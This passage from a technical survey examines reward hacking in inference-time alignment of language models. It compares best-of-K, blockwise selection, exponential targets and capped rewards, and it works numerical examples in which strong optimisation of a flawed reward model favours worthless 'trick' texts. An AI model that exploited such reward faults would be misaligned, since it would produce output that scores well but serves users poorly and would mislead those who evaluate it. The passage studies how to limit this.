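*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that fine-tuning, whether PPO-based or with direct methods such as DPO, also harms true quality when it optimises an imperfect reward strongly and moves the model far from the base model. It recommends limits on inference-time search for the same reason. Few experiments compare guidance and fine-tuning on the same faulty reward, so it isn't clear which does more harm at equal divergence. Guidance is easier to reduce once someone notices a fault, but it has a second source of error because the auxiliary model only approximates the oracle.

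### Sampling from the target or maximising the score

One argument for sampling from q* is that it limits the effect of faults in the reward model. Suppose 49.5% of a base model's texts are good and score 1, 49.5% are poor and score 0, and the remaining 1% are worthless but wrongly score 10. Best-of-K returns a good text 93% of the time at K = 6, but only 60% at K = 50 and 5% at K = 300. The average score keeps rising as K grows, because a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one of the worthless texts that score 10.

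If we turn the score into a yes-or-no verdict that accepts any text scoring at least 1, sampling from the accepted texts gives a good one 98% of the time, however much computation is available. Conditioning on acceptance can't raise the probability of any text by more than a factor of 1/R(prompt), which here is about 2. Rohatgi and colleagues cite this kind of robustness, along with experimental evidence, as a reason to treat guided generation as sampling rather than as a search for the highest score.

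The argument is weaker when success is rare, because 1/R(prompt) is then large. If only 0.1% of the base model's texts were good and 1% were tricks, 91% of the accepted texts would be tricks. A graded reward removes the protection if its scores can be extreme. At η = 1, the weight exp(r/η) gives each trick text about 8,000 times the weight of a good one, and sampling from q* in the first example would produce tricks 99% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem covers such exponential targets as well as best-of-K. Under its assumptions, true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. In the harmful case, it rises to a peak and then falls. Their method, HedgeTune, searches for that peak, but it needs true scores as well as the reward model's scores.

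Best-of-K can't make any text more than K times as likely as it was under the base model. Blockwise selection weakens this protection. With K = 6 and three blocks, it can make a text up to 216 times as likely, even though it samples no more tokens than best-of-6.

Capping the reward restores a limit for exponential targets. If rewards lie between 0 and B, no text can become more than exp(B/η) times as likely, so the KL divergence is at most B/η. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that reward hacking arises in inference-time methods and that a bounded reward can reduce it.

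They worry mainly about the opposite danger, that staying close to the base model preserves its faults. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. With these values as rewards and η = 1, q* gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 raises this to 69%. They prove that, when rewards are capped at B, the reward that best serves the user is B for answers whose value is above a threshold and 0 for those below it. The threshold is the average value of the resulting model's answers, and samples from the base model are enough to estimate it. GPT-4 judged the results at least as good as each baseline's in more than 66% of comparisons on average.

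The proof assumes that the learned reward is what the user really wants. In the example with trick texts, a cap of B = η works well. The threshold is 0.87, so good texts earn the reward, and the model produces good texts 72% of the time and trick texts 1.5% of the time. At B = 5η, the threshold rises to 6.2, so only trick texts earn the reward, and they make up 60% of the output.
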